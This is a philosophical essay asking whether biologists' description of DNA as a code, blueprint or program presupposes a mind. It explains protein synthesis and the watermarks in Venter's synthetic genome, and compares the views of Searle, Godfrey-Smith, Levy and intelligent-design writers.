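# Original and derived intentionality: whether calling DNA a code or blueprint presupposes a mind

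## Original and derived meaning, and how a cell makes protein from DNA

DNA is the long chain molecule that cells copy when they divide and from which they make their proteins. Biologists describe it with words from writing and engineering. They call DNA a code, a template or a blueprint, and say that genes carry information and that the cell transcribes, translates and reads them. Outside biology, these words apply to things people do or make. A cipher works because sender and receiver have agreed on it, and the lines on a blueprint stand for walls because architects and builders take them that way. Because DNA has no apparent designer, philosophers disagree about what the words claim when applied to it. Some argue that calling DNA a code presupposes a mind that gives it meaning. Others consider the vocabulary a useful metaphor that is strictly false. Still others hold that evolution, or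 physical correlation alone, can give a molecule content that no mind assigned to it.

Judging between these views requires terms for the ways a thing can have meaning and some knowledge of how a cell makes protein from DNA.

### Being about something

Philosophers call the general phenomenon *intentionality*, which Dennett and Haugeland's "Intentionality" (1987) defines as "aboutness." Beliefs and films can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, such as Poseidon. Chemistry has no relation like that, since a molecule cannot bind to a partner that does not exist.

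The word "intentionality" comes from medieval philosophy, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. An intention, in the everyday sense of a plan to do something, is only one of the mental states that have intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, says that intentions, beliefs and judgements are all about something, and that none is more essential to intentionality than the others. The American philosopher John Searle capitalised the word throughout his 1983 book on the subject to avoid confusion with the everyday sense, as Jafarov (2019) notes in *Intentionality and Perception*. To ask whether a gene has intentionality is to ask whether it is about anything, or has a content that something could get right or wrong. This is different from asking whether the gene wants anything or whether somebody made it for a purpose, since a chair has a purpose without being about anything.

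Franz Brentano, who brought the term "intentionality" back into use in 1874, held that everything mental has it and nothing physical does. The claim about physical things looks wrong, because the needle of a car's fuel gauge is about the amount of fuel in the tank, and the gauge has no mind. Speaks suggests that Brentano's defenders can answer that the gauge gets its aboutness from the people who build and use such instruments, and that only minds have aboutness that doesn't come from something else.

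### Borrowed meaning and figures of speech

The American philosopher John Haugeland coined the term *original intentionality* for intentionality that is, in Speaks's definition, "not explicable in terms of other intentional phenomena". He uses it near the end of *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981), an introduction to the idea that thinking is a kind of computing, where he considers what a sceptic might say even a perfectly behaved computer lacks. On the sceptic's view, the symbols inside the computer have only *derived* intentionality, because they mean only what people use them to mean, as smoke signals and writing do. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba." The ink marks are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them.

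In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle adds a third category and introduces all three with sentences about thirst. When a man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty, he ascribes to himself a real state that involves a desire to drink. When he says his unwatered lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively, because the lawn is merely in a condition in which *he* would be thirsty. When he explains that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally again, but the meaning he describes does not belong to the letters themselves. The letters could have meant something else, or nothing, and have their meaning only because French speakers give it to them.

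Searle calls the lawn's condition *as-if intentionality* and insists that it is not intentionality at all. It is easy to confuse with derived intentionality, since both come up in talk about instruments. A thermometer that shows 22°C, an example from Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), has derived intentionality. People defined the scale, so there is a correct answer to what the figure stands for. Searle's thermostat, which he says "perceives" changes in temperature, has only as-if intentionality. We could stop describing it that way without leaving out any fact about it. Searle thinks that anyone who rejects the distinction between as-if and actual intentionality will end up saying that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth.

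The dispute about DNA is over which of the three categories applies to claims like "this gene carries the instructions for insulin." If the claim is as-if talk, a biologist could in principle drop it and lose only convenience. If the gene has derived intentionality, somebody must have given it its meaning. If it has original intentionality, the claim is literally true and the gene's meaning doesn't depend on anybody, but we would need to explain how a molecule came to have it.

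### Why "original" need not mean "intrinsic"

Searle calls meaning that is not derived "intrinsic", and many writers use the word interchangeably with Haugeland's "original". Keshet, for instance, defines intrinsic intentionality as aboutness that is inherent to a system and does not depend on outside interpretation. That definition combines two conditions. Content is original if it did not come from something that already had meaning, and it is intrinsic, in the usual sense of the word, if a thing has it by its own nature, whatever the thing's history and surroundings. In Searle's illustration, the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth.

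Searle says he does not use "intrinsic" in this usual sense. He uses it to mean the real thing, as opposed to the as-if and derived cases. Still, he describes intrinsic intentionality as part of the biological nature of humans and certain animals, and he does not believe in contents that essentially involve relations to things outside the mind. His theory therefore leaves little room for one of the two conditions to hold without the other, though in other theories this can happen.

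Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks whether original meaning is the same thing as intrinsic meaning, using the example of a vending machine built in the United States that goes into a certain internal state whenever it accepts a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa, struck in American mints from the same stock, causes exactly the same state. In the United States, a quarter-balboa is a slug, and the machine makes a mistake if it accepts one. In Panama, if the local drinks franchise chose the machine for its ability to take quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and the American quarter is the slug. The machine itself is the same in both countries, but what its internal state means depends on who selected it and for what purpose.

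Since people did the selecting, this meaning is borrowed. But suppose no people are involved. Speaks lists the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory among the leading theories of mental content. On her theory, an internal state has the content that *p* if its biological function is to be present when *p* is the case. A mechanism's biological function depends on its history, and is to do whatever its ancestors did that led to their being copied. Two physically identical states with different ancestries could then differ in content, just as the vending machine's state did in its two countries, so the content would not be intrinsic in the usual sense. It could still be original, provided natural selection has no meanings of its own to pass on. Dennett goes further and denies that even human minds have any deeper, unborrowed kind of meaning.

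Even if one rejects Millikan's theory, an argument that DNA has no content by its chemical nature alone does not show that its content is derived. Haugeland allowed for this when he wrote that, magic aside, original intentionality must depend on whether an object has a suitable structure or suitable dispositions *relative to the environment*, and so on more than the object alone.

### From DNA to protein

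A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a shape that largely determines its behaviour. Cells build proteins from twenty standard amino acids, and the order of the amino acids in the chain depends on the order of the bases in a gene. Bases are chemical groups arranged along DNA: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). DNA has two strands, and each base on one strand bonds with a particular partner on the other, A with T and G with C, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other.

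Take a stretch of twelve bases, ATGCTATGGTAA. The opposite strand, written in the same left-to-right order, is TACGATACCATT.

In the first step, *transcription*, an enzyme called RNA polymerase attaches to the DNA ahead of the gene, separates the two strands and moves along one of them, the template strand. As it moves, it links together the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that has uracil (U) where DNA has thymine (T). A block normally joins the chain only if it pairs with the exposed base on the template. The template TACGATACCATT therefore yields AUGCUAUGGUAA, which is the same sequence as the other DNA strand but with U in place of T. Biologists call this copy messenger RNA. Bacteria use it directly, while animal and plant cells usually cut sections out of it first.

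The ribosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein, then makes the protein in a step called *translation*. Amino acids need *transfer RNAs* to bring them to the messenger and line them up along it. These small folded molecules have three exposed bases, the anticodon, at one end and an attachment point for an amino acid at the other. The anticodon pairs with three bases of the messenger, called a codon.

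Enzymes called *aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* determine which amino acid each transfer RNA carries by attaching it before the transfer RNA reaches the ribosome. Most organisms have about one of these enzymes for each amino acid. The enzyme for leucine has a pocket that fits leucine. Using energy from ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, it makes leucine reactive, then bonds it to the end of the transfer RNAs that fit another part of its surface. Several of these enzymes also remove amino acids they have attached by mistake. The ribosome checks the pairing of codon and anticodon but barely checks the amino acid, so a wrongly loaded transfer RNA will generally put the wrong amino acid into the chain. The link between the codon CUA and leucine thus depends on the enzyme that binds both leucine and the matching transfer RNA.

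The ribosome stops at the first AUG on the example messenger, where a transfer RNA carrying methionine pairs with that codon. A transfer RNA carrying leucine pairs with the next codon, CUA. The ribosome bonds the methionine to the leucine, moves three bases along, and adds tryptophan in the same way. No ordinary transfer RNA matches UAA, so a protein called a release factor binds there instead and frees the chain.

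| | Codon 1 | Codon 2 | Codon 3 | Codon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA strand | ATG | CTA | TGG | TAA |
| Template strand | TAC | GAT | ACC | ATT |
| Messenger RNA | AUG | CUA | UGG | UAA |
| Anticodon of the transfer RNA | UAC | GAU | ACC | none |
| Result | methionine | leucine | tryptophan | chain released |

Three amino acids are too few for a working protein, but the example shows that the product depends on where the ribosome starts. The table shows gaps between the triplets, but the molecule has none. The example contains a second AUG, starting at its sixth base, and a ribosome that began there would join methionine to valine. In bacteria, a short sequence just ahead of the proper AUG normally holds the ribosome in the right place. Losing a single base does similar damage. Without its fourth base, the messenger becomes AUG UAU GGU AA, which gives methionine, tyrosine and glycine,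 with no stop triplet. Biologists call this a frameshift.

There are 64 possible codons. In the standard table, 61 of them correspond to amino acids, often several to the same one, and three (UAA, UAG and UGA) are stops. Strictly, the *genetic code* is this table. It is neither the genome, which is all of an organism's DNA, nor a complete recipe for building the organism. The account above, from polymerase to release factor, describes only shapes that fit, bonds that form and molecules that move. The dispute is about whether "CUA stands for leucine" adds anything to that account or merely abbreviates it.

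### Names and quotations in a bacterial genome

In 2010 a team at the institute of the American geneticist Craig Venter made a DNA molecule that also contains unmistakable writing. *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* (Gibson, Glass and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team started with a computer file of the genome sequence of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, had pieces of the sequence made chemically, joined them into one chromosome of 1,077,947 base pairs, and transplanted it into cells of a related species. The resulting cells, which had the synthetic genome as their only DNA, grew and divided. The team named the strain JCVI-syn1.0.

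To tell their genome from the natural one, they replaced parts of it with four "watermarks" of 1,246, 1,081, 1,109 and 1,222 base pairs. Experiments had shown that the cell could do without the original sequence at two of the sites, and the team predicted the same for the other two. The watermarks encode unique identifiers, and the team designed them to limit their translation into peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The code is a table that matches base triplets to characters. Science News' *Genome from a bottle* describes an alphabet with punctuation, and lists among the contents a key to the code, the names of team members, and a line from James Joyce that ends "to recreate life out of life". Popular Science's *Venter Institute's Synthetic Cell Genome Contains Hidden Messages* (2010) adds a web address that readers could visit to prove they had cracked the code. Three of the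 team are the inventors on a later US patent for the technique, granted to the company Codex DNA. The patent, *Encoding text into nucleic acid sequences* (Hutchison, Montague and Smith, 2020), describes the text as a "non-genetic message" with a much reduced chance of biological effect.

An earlier synthetic genome from the same institute spelled out its watermarks in amino acids. Biochemists abbreviate each amino acid to a letter, so a run of codons for cysteine, arginine, alanine, isoleucine and glycine spells CRAIG. Reading this kind of watermark requires both the genetic code and the biochemists' abbreviations, and only twenty letters are available. The 2010 table assigns characters directly to triplets. CTA and TGG, which specify leucine and tryptophan in a gene, each stand for a character of text in a watermark.

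This is a pure case of derived meaning. Had the team drawn up another table, the same bases would have spelled something else, with no change in the molecule. But readers can't assign derived meaning however they like, as an example from Haugeland shows. He imagines a machine that prints strings made from fifteen arithmetical signs, which look like gibberish when the signs are read in the usual way. There are over a trillion ways of reassigning the signs, yet under one of them every string in his sample becomes a true equation, and finding that one is a discovery. Codebreakers faced a similar problem with the watermarks. *Using Arc to decode Venter's secret DNA watermark* (2010), a programmer's account, treats the letter table as a puzzle to solve. The team's practice, together with the English language, made a solution correct. The key inside the genome does not alter this, since it is itself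 in the code, and only somebody who has worked out the table can read it.

The cell copies the watermarks along with the rest of its DNA but makes little or no use of them. In National Geographic's *Frankenstein Was Here*, the bioengineer Drew Endy said that "graffiti" would be a better word than "watermark" for the names in the earlier genome, because mutations in a living cell would eventually turn "Craig Venter" into gibberish. The garbled name would presumably not harm the cells that carried it.

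Gibson and colleagues checked the chromosome's DNA against the sequence in their files and called departures from it errors. The finished genome had eight unplanned single-base changes, an 85-base-pair duplication and a stray piece of *E. coli* DNA, but these were harmless and the cells still grew. An earlier version of the genome had a fatal error and produced no colonies when put into recipient cells. The team swapped natural segments for synthetic ones until they had narrowed the fault to one segment, where they found a single missing base in *dnaA*, a gene the bacterium needs to copy its chromosome. The deletion had caused a frameshift. Once the team restored the base, the transplants worked.

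Judged against the team's files, both the harmless changes and the fatal one were errors. But the bacterium had no access to the files, and a wild *Mycoplasma* that lost the same base would fail in the same way with no file to compare it with. A misspelt watermark is wrong only because people meant to write something else. Is the loss of a base from *dnaA* also an error, by a standard that nobody set, or does it merely replace one chemical process with another?

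## What the words code, template, blueprint and program claim about DNA

Calling the lost base in *dnaA* an error treats the gene as something like a text or a plan. Biologists use several such comparisons and mean different things by each. A *template* is a surface that puts other things in order because they fit it. A *code* pairs the members of one set with the members of another through an intermediary, such as a telegraph operator who turns Morse dots and dashes into letters. A *blueprint* depicts a finished object part by part. A *program* is a set of instructions that a machine carries out in order. Whether DNA is literally any of these depends on the process. A word that accurately describes how DNA is copied or how a protein is made may not describe how a limb grows.

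### Template and code

"Template" is the easiest of the four to defend. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands separate and each exposed base pairs with the base that fits it, so the old strand determines the sequence of the new one by contact alone. Transcription works the same way. The word needs qualifying at the ribosome, where messenger RNA is a template for the transfer RNAs but not for the amino acids they carry. It does not apply to body parts such as limbs, because no molecule in the embryo is a template for them.

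*On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"* (Godfrey-Smith 2000) recounts that biologists wanted templates partly to escape a regress. Each step in a cell's chemistry seemed to require its own enzyme, and enzymes are proteins. If enzymes put the amino acids of every protein in order, then making those enzymes would require other enzymes, and so on. A template, which is a surface along which amino acids line up, stops the regress as long as the cell can also copy the template.

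A template need not involve a code. In DNA copying, A pairs with T by direct fit and the product is more DNA. In translation, the product is chemically different from the template, so some rule has to connect base triplets with amino acids. Transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them provide that rule. It applies to each triplet separately. CUA adds leucine whatever triplets are beside it, so the protein's sequence follows from the triplets and their order. Godfrey-Smith adds that the rule is largely arbitrary, since nothing in leucine's own chemistry assigns it to CUA, though biologists dispute this. By the definition above, translation uses a code and copying does not. Limb growth involves translation at every stage, but nobody has found a similar rule that connects stretches of DNA with fingers.

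Even in translation, the genetic code differs from the watermark table in Venter's bacterium. The table matches DNA sequences to typed characters, which are themselves symbols, while the genetic code matches codons to amino acids such as leucine, which don't stand for anything further.

### What "code" meant in the 1950s

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote of a "code-script" in the chromosomes in 1944, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. According to Godfrey-Smith, Schrödinger's official meaning was that an all-penetrating mind could predict the organism from its genes. This mind only makes predictions, so he could have left it out and said that the genes determine the organism in suitable conditions.

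The word "code" took on a more definite use after Watson and Crick published the double helix in 1953. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann 2015) examines the papers, letters and notebooks in which Francis Crick, James Watson, the cosmologist George Gamow and their colleagues worked on protein synthesis between 1953 and 1958. Crick and two co-authors used the term "coding" for the problem of how a sequence of four kinds of base could determine a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid. One base per amino acid is too few, and pairs of bases give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Triplets give 64, which is more than enough, but the role of the surplus then has to be explained.

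In a proposal sent to *Nature* in October 1953, Gamow suggested that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped holes along the double helix, with a base at each of the four corners. Other schemes followed, and Gamow, Crick and their circle called most of them codes.

| Scheme | Origin | What selects an amino acid | Do neighbouring units share bases? | How the amino acid attaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
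| Diamond | Gamow, 1954 | Four bases around a hole in DNA | Yes | Directly |
| Sequential | Teller, 1954 | Two bases and the previous amino acid | Yes | Directly |
| Comma-less | Crick, Griffith and Orgel, 1957 | Three bases of RNA or DNA | No | Directly or through an adaptor |
| Actual code | Experiments from 1961 | Three bases of messenger RNA | No | Through transfer RNA |

These were guesses about chemistry, and some had consequences one could check on paper. If triplets overlap as much as possible, the message AUGCUA contains AUG, UGC, GCU and CUA. Each triplet then fixes the first two bases of the next, so only four triplets can follow it and many amino acid sequences become impossible. In 1957 Sydney Brenner argued on such grounds that no overlapping triplet code could be right.

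The comma-less scheme addressed the problem of where to start reading. Crick, Griffith and Orgel supposed that only some triplets specify an amino acid, and that a ribosome starting at the wrong base would read only triplets that specify nothing. AAA cannot be one of the meaningful triplets, because in AAAAAA a ribosome starting one base late would read AAA again. CCC, GGG and UUU are ruled out for the same reason. The remaining sixty triplets fall into twenty groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which all occur in ACGACG. Only one triplet from each group can be meaningful, so there can be at most twenty, which is the number of amino acids. Crick, Griffith and Orgel found 288 ways to choose the twenty triplets.

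The comma-less code was elegant but wrong. Szymanski's *Reading meatphors in DNA (and RNA)* describes the 1961 experiment in which Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg used RNA made entirely of uracil and obtained a chain made entirely of phenylalanine. UUU therefore specifies an amino acid, which no comma-less code allows.

Stegmann concludes that "code" in these years referred to *mechanism sketches*, which are partial and often mistaken descriptions of a mechanism's parts and how they produce a result. The same people also used "scheme" and "assignment" for these proposals. Stegmann found no proposal that had a recognisably semantic property, and the ones in which amino acids fitted the template directly left no room for arbitrariness. The way the people who brought "code" into molecular biology used the word therefore gives little support to the claim that it always presupposes a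 mind.

But his evidence covers a small group over about five years, and a word can pick up implications that its first users did not intend. The group also used the word loosely. In a second 1953 paper, Watson and Crick called the base sequence itself "the code that carries the genetical information", a sense that Stegmann sets aside.

The historian Lily Kay argued that wartime cryptography and Gamow's military connections did much to bring the word "code" into biology, and that the codon table is, strictly speaking, a table of correlations rather than a code. Stegmann replies that replacing "code" with "scheme" would leave out something important. People use conventional codes to produce one string of symbols from another, and the biologists were looking for a mapping by which one kind of sequence could generate another. He admits that the comparison is partial, since the molecules are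 not symbols.

The comparison seems to have helped more in posing the question than in answering it. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) counts it as a success because it gave biologists a new research strategy. But Szymanski reports that the theorists' calculations never yielded the table, and that biochemists filled it in through laboratory experiments.

### Coding for proteins and coding for traits

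Biologists and psychologists also say that genes code for traits of whole organisms. Godfrey-Smith quotes Frank Sulloway, who wrote in 1998 that researchers believe in genes that "code for altruistic behavior" because some of the traits behind it are moderately heritable. This means that genetically similar people tend to resemble each other in those traits. "Code for" must mean more than "cause" here, because if researchers had traced cooperation to people's surroundings instead, nobody would have said that the surroundings code for it.

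Godfrey-Smith accepts that genes differ from other causes, but only at the step where the cell puts amino acids in order. On his view, a gene codes for the order of amino acids in a protein and nothing else, not even the shape into which the protein folds. A gene's effects can extend further down the causal chain, to traits such as camouflage or cooperation, but the gene does not code for those traits. Similarly, someone who orders an extra-large pizza knowing that it will make the delivery late has not ordered a late delivery.

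The pizza example shows that a message can have effects that aren't part of its content, but it doesn't show where a gene's content ends. The customer's words and wishes determine the content of a pizza order, and a gene has no equivalent of the customer. Godfrey-Smith instead ascribes coding only where doing so helps to solve a problem, and the only case he finds is the ordering of amino acids. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who defended a wider use of informational language, relied on what natural selection shaped a gene to do to determine its content.

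To support his limit on what genes code for, Godfrey-Smith imagines a world without a genetic code, using a mechanism that biologists once considered seriously. Genes are proteins, held stretched out on the chromosome, and twenty kinds of connector molecule copy them. Each kind binds a particular amino acid in the chain on one side and a loose amino acid of the same kind on the other, and the loose ones then join into a new protein. The gene is a *sample* of the protein, and nothing in the cell represents the protein. Once made, proteins would still catalyse reactions and switch genes on and off, bodies would still develop, and offspring would still inherit their parents' traits. If coding can be removed without changing the path from protein to limb, then coding is no part of what connects a gene with a limb.

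He underestimates one difference between the two worlds. In the actual world, losing one base can ruin a whole gene through a frameshift, as it did with *dnaA*, whereas in the codeless world, losing one unit from a gene would remove one amino acid from the protein and leave the rest intact. Selection would therefore act on different variants. The code thus affects more than the local chemistry, though this doesn't restore the claim that genes code for traits.

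In Godfrey-Smith's imagined world, proteins make more of the same protein, and one could insist that each protein codes for itself. Godfrey-Smith answers that nobody would have a biological reason to say so. Stegmann suspects that the example relies too much on arbitrariness, since Gamow called the diamond scheme a code even though it wasn't arbitrary. But the diamond scheme produced protein from DNA, not from the same protein, so one can refuse to call the imagined case a code without appealing to arbitrariness.

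Godfrey-Smith concedes that in a strict philosophical discussion one can always deny that genes code. The codon table is a rule about which causes have which effects, and it need not be a rule of interpretation. He keeps the word "code" because the rule is peculiar and biologists solved a hard problem by finding it.

### Program

Cells in the codeless world could also switch protein genes on and off in the same orderly sequences as real cells, so whatever leads biologists to speak of a program could exist without a code. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether biologists should speak of a program at all.

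The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the comparison of DNA to a program in 1961. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, warn against confusing two uses of the word "program". A *developmental* program is the regular series of steps by which an embryo grows. A *genetic* program is a supposed set of instructions in the DNA that explains those steps. The regular order in which embryos develop is evidence only for the developmental program.

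Translation comes closest to literally executing a program, since the ribosome works through the codons in order until it reaches a stop codon. The comparison is weaker for the growth of an organ, which is what people usually have in mind. The cells of a growing limb transcribe many genes at once, and the order of genes along the chromosome is mostly unrelated to the order in which they are used. The Hox genes, which help to lay out the body and limbs, are an exception. The best example of a program step is a set of *E. coli* genes for digesting lactose, which the bacterium transcribes only if glucose is absent and lactose is present. Mitchell and Cheney point out that this near on-off behaviour is unusual. The activity of most genes varies by degrees and at random from moment to moment.

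Jacob called the genetic program "a model borrowed from electronic computers" and likened the genetic material to magnetic tape, which is separate from the machine that runs it. *The Organism as a System*, a paper on the biologist Paul Weiss, argues that organisms have no such division between software and hardware. In a cell, many of the proteins that switch genes on and off are products of other genes, so DNA, unlike a tape, keeps rebuilding the machinery that runs it. Schrödinger had seen the difficulty in 1944, when he called his own term "code-script" too narrow because chromosomes also help to bring about the development they foreshadow.

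### Blueprint

The word "blueprint" appears in textbooks as well as popular science. Godfrey-Smith quotes a 1986 textbook that calls the genotype "a blueprint for the organism". Yet of the four words, it fits development worst. Mitchell and Cheney observe that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. No stretch of DNA is the plan of a thumb in the way that part of an architect's drawing is the plan of a room. A blueprint also shows the finished building but usually not how to build it, and it leaves little room for the differences that appear even between genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions.

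Limb development shows how much the genome leaves unspecified. According to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), only the precursors of bone and of the deeper layer of skin are present at first, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. If a mutation changes the skeleton, the surrounding tissues adjust without separate mutations of their own. By contrast, an architect who moved a wall on a blueprint would have to redraw the pipes. One genome can also produce quite different bodies, as in many ants and bees, where a larva can become a worker or a queen depending on its environment.

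Mitchell and Cheney accept that a gene is literally a kind of blueprint for its protein, since triplets of bases match amino acids one by one. But the comparison holds only for the order of amino acids in the chain, and the gene has no built-in division into triplets, because the grouping depends on where the ribosome starts.

A recipe is a better comparison for the organism, because a cook sets up the conditions and chemical reactions produce the dish. Mitchell used this comparison in an earlier book. But it doesn't explain how DNA sets up the conditions or how to model the process.

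### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney take their replacement from machine learning. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. A network trained on pictures of horses cannot store every picture in that layer, so it stores a small set of numbers, called *latent variables*, that capture what the pictures have in common. The half of the network before the middle layer, the encoder, produces these numbers, and the half after it, the decoder, turns them back into a picture. In a *variational* autoencoder, the middle layer holds ranges of probable values, and sampling from these ranges lets the decoder produce horses that appear in none of the training pictures.

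In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the latent variables, and the development of the embryo is the decoder. Mitchell and Cheney say that DNA sequences directly encode only *differential affinity*, the tendency to bind some molecules more readily than others. Some sequences specify proteins that regulate genes, while others are the sites where those proteins bind. The genes thus form a network in which binding strengths act as connection weights. Together the weights make some cell states stable and others unstable, as hills and valleys channel a rolling ball. The biologist Conrad Waddington drew this landscape in 1957, showing each gene as a peg with ropes that pull on the ground from below at many points.

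The comparison explains results that would be puzzling if DNA were a blueprint. Breeders can change one trait of an animal without changing the average of others, even though the same genes affect several traits. Similarly, users of some image models can change a generated face's age without changing its expression, although no single latent variable represents either.

Mitchell and Cheney also list ways the genome differs from a variational autoencoder. An embryo builds its own decoder as it grows, starting with proteins it inherits from the egg. Its randomness comes from molecular noise in development, whereas the autoencoder's is in its stored variables. Each animal inherits a finished genome, while each new network trains from scratch. They claim that both are generative models, not that the genome is an autoencoder, and they concede that biology has a history of borrowing the latest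 technology as a metaphor. They also accept that the genome and the fertilised egg together might be a better candidate for the model than the genome alone.

A further difference matters more for the question of meaning. An autoencoder trained on horses produces a *picture* of a horse, which is about horses because people made and chose the photographs, whereas the cat that a genome produces is not about anything. Training also compares each output with an example, while selection happens because some cats leave more offspring than others, without any comparison to a stored pattern. One can therefore accept Mitchell and Cheney's whole account of how genes shape bodies and still ask whether the genome is a model *of* the organism, as a map is a map of a town, or only a cause of it.

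Nerlich (2024) reports in *Using Claude for science communication* that Mitchell and Cheney's "generative model" proposal caused a stir as a preprint. It appeared in *Trends in Genetics* in 2025, directly before a related paper by Benedikt Hartl and Michael Levin on learning in evolving lineages and machines. Mitchell and Cheney admit that the term is unlikely to help the general public much.

### Metaphor, useful fiction or technical term

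Some philosophers would prefer less of this vocabulary. Susan Oyama's book *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) prompted much of the criticism. She and others in her tradition object to a picture in which genes supply the information and everything else in development is raw material or background. A limb's development depends on the contents of the fertilised egg and on the environment as well as on genes, and changing any of these can change the outcome. Mitchell and Cheney partly agree, but reply that the genome still has a distinctive role and that the egg's contents depend on the mother's DNA.

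According to Levy's *Information in Biology*, Sahotra Sarkar and Paul Griffiths also worry that people who hear that genes contain information for a trait will conclude that the trait can be predicted from the genes in any environment. Sarkar goes further than most critics and, as Godfrey-Smith reports, thinks even "coding" becomes less apt as biologists learn more molecular detail, especially about complex organisms.

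Levy agrees that talk of information in cells is not literally true, but he thinks it is useful. He borrows a theory of fiction from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who starts from children's games of make-believe. Suppose two children have agreed to pretend that tree stumps are bears. When one shouts that there is a huge bear ahead, the other learns that there is a large stump there. The rules of the game connect what the children pretend with what is really there, so a false sentence can convey a fact.

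Biologists do the same, Levy argues, when they say that the pancreas sends muscle cells a message that blood sugar is high. The pretence picks out where an influence starts and ends and how changes at the two ends correspond, and it leaves out most of the chemistry in between. It is optional. Biologists could describe food as a signal to the gut, for example, but they don't. Once they do describe a process this way, though, the description can be wrong, and a student who names the adrenal gland as the sender of the blood sugar message has made a mistake about the body.

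Levy has several reasons for denying that talk of information in biology is literal. One is that people also apply it to hormones and even to ions that pass between neighbouring cells, and no single theory of meaning seems to cover all these cases. Another is that textbooks hedge, writing for instance that a stretch of DNA "can be said to" interpret a signal. The strongest comes from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg. Somebody can believe that Napoleon was exiled to Elba without believing that the victor of Austerlitz was, because beliefs depend on how a person thinks of their object. But if a gene codes for a protein, it does so however the protein is described. At least some talk of genetic content therefore lacks a usual mark of intentionality. This counts against ascribing anything like a belief to a gene, though it leaves room for a less demanding kind of content. Levy acknowledges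 that DNA is also an awkward case for his own scheme, because it is unclear who the sender would be.

A metaphor can acquire a definition, which answers the objection that these words are only metaphors. Szymanski notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* now lists the genetic code among the main meanings of "code". An experiment could refute the claim that CUA codes for leucine, and a biologist could restate that claim in terms of transfer RNAs and enzymes, without any word borrowed from writing. "Template" has an equally exact use, but "program" and "blueprint" have no exact use that covers the growth of an organ.

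This defence makes the sentence literally true by removing any claim about meaning from it. Stegmann accepts this, holding that claims about the code involve only ordinary causes and structures. Others think the word "code" implies more. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, writes that biologists who say that codons code for amino acids seem to ascribe a kind of instruction to them, and a cell could disobey an instruction.

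The deletion in *dnaA* shows the difference. Any ribosome that translated the shortened gene would have followed the standard table at every codon and produced the useless protein that the table predicts. If "code" means only the table, nothing went wrong in translation, and nothing in the table makes the original sequence the right one. Calling the deletion an error requires a standard from outside the table, and on one view only a mind can supply it.

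## The argument that a code needs a mind

The idea that only a mind could set such a standard is part of a short argument that creationist authors and academic philosophers use to reach opposite conclusions.

1. DNA is literally a code.
2. A code is an assignment of meanings to tokens, where a token is any physical item that stands for something, such as a Morse dot.
3. Only a mind can assign meanings.
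4. Therefore a mind assigned meanings to DNA.

Anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion that a mind is behind DNA. But a reader who finds that conclusion unbelievable can still accept that codes need meanings and meanings need minds, and infer instead that DNA is not literally a code.

Intelligent design writers, who argue that living things show evidence of a designer, accept all three premises. Two of the best known are the German engineer Werner Gitt and the American philosopher of science Stephen Meyer. Searle agrees that meanings come from minds, and in his view talk of genetic codes is as-if talk. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that physical states become symbols only when an experiencing agent, whom he calls the *mapmaker*, sorts them into an alphabet. His argument is about computers, but it carries over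 to genes. The table compares these positions with three others from the earlier sections.

| View | Is DNA literally a code? | Does a code assign meanings? | Can only a mind assign them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent design | Yes | Yes | Yes | A designer assigned the meanings |
| Searle | No | Yes | Yes | Genetic talk is as-if talk |
| Lerchner, extended to genes | No, unless a cell is a mapmaker | Yes | Yes | Stable molecules, no symbols |
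| Levy | No | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | A useful fiction |
| Stegmann | Yes | No | Not relevant | A mapping without meaning |
| Teleosemantic accounts of genes | Yes | Yes | No | Natural selection does the work of a mind |

### Two senses of "code"

One reply is that DNA is only chemistry. The forum post *Code as an Analogy of DNA?* contrasts it with ASCII, the standard that matches numbers to typed characters. The post argues that ASCII uses symbols as abstract representations, whereas making a protein is a complicated reaction with no abstraction in it. As a test, it suggests building a gene out of Lego and seeing whether a Lego amino acid comes out.

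The test is weaker evidence than it seems. A Lego gene would fail because a ribosome cannot bind Lego, just as a telegraph receiver cannot respond to ink. The Venter team kept its genome sequence in a computer file, which no ribosome could have used until chemists turned it into DNA. A telegraph uses a code even though it works entirely by physics, so the fact that translation obeys the laws of chemistry can't show that it uses no code.

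A discussion on the same forum, *"The genetic code is a real code" is this debate over yet?*, contains a better point. One participant distinguishes an *index*, which is causally linked to what it indicates, as smoke is to fire, from a *symbol*, whose link is conventional or historically contingent, as with words and traffic lights. The participant classes codons mostly as indices and adds that few people would call a footprint a code for the animal that made it, so two people using the word "code" may mean different things.

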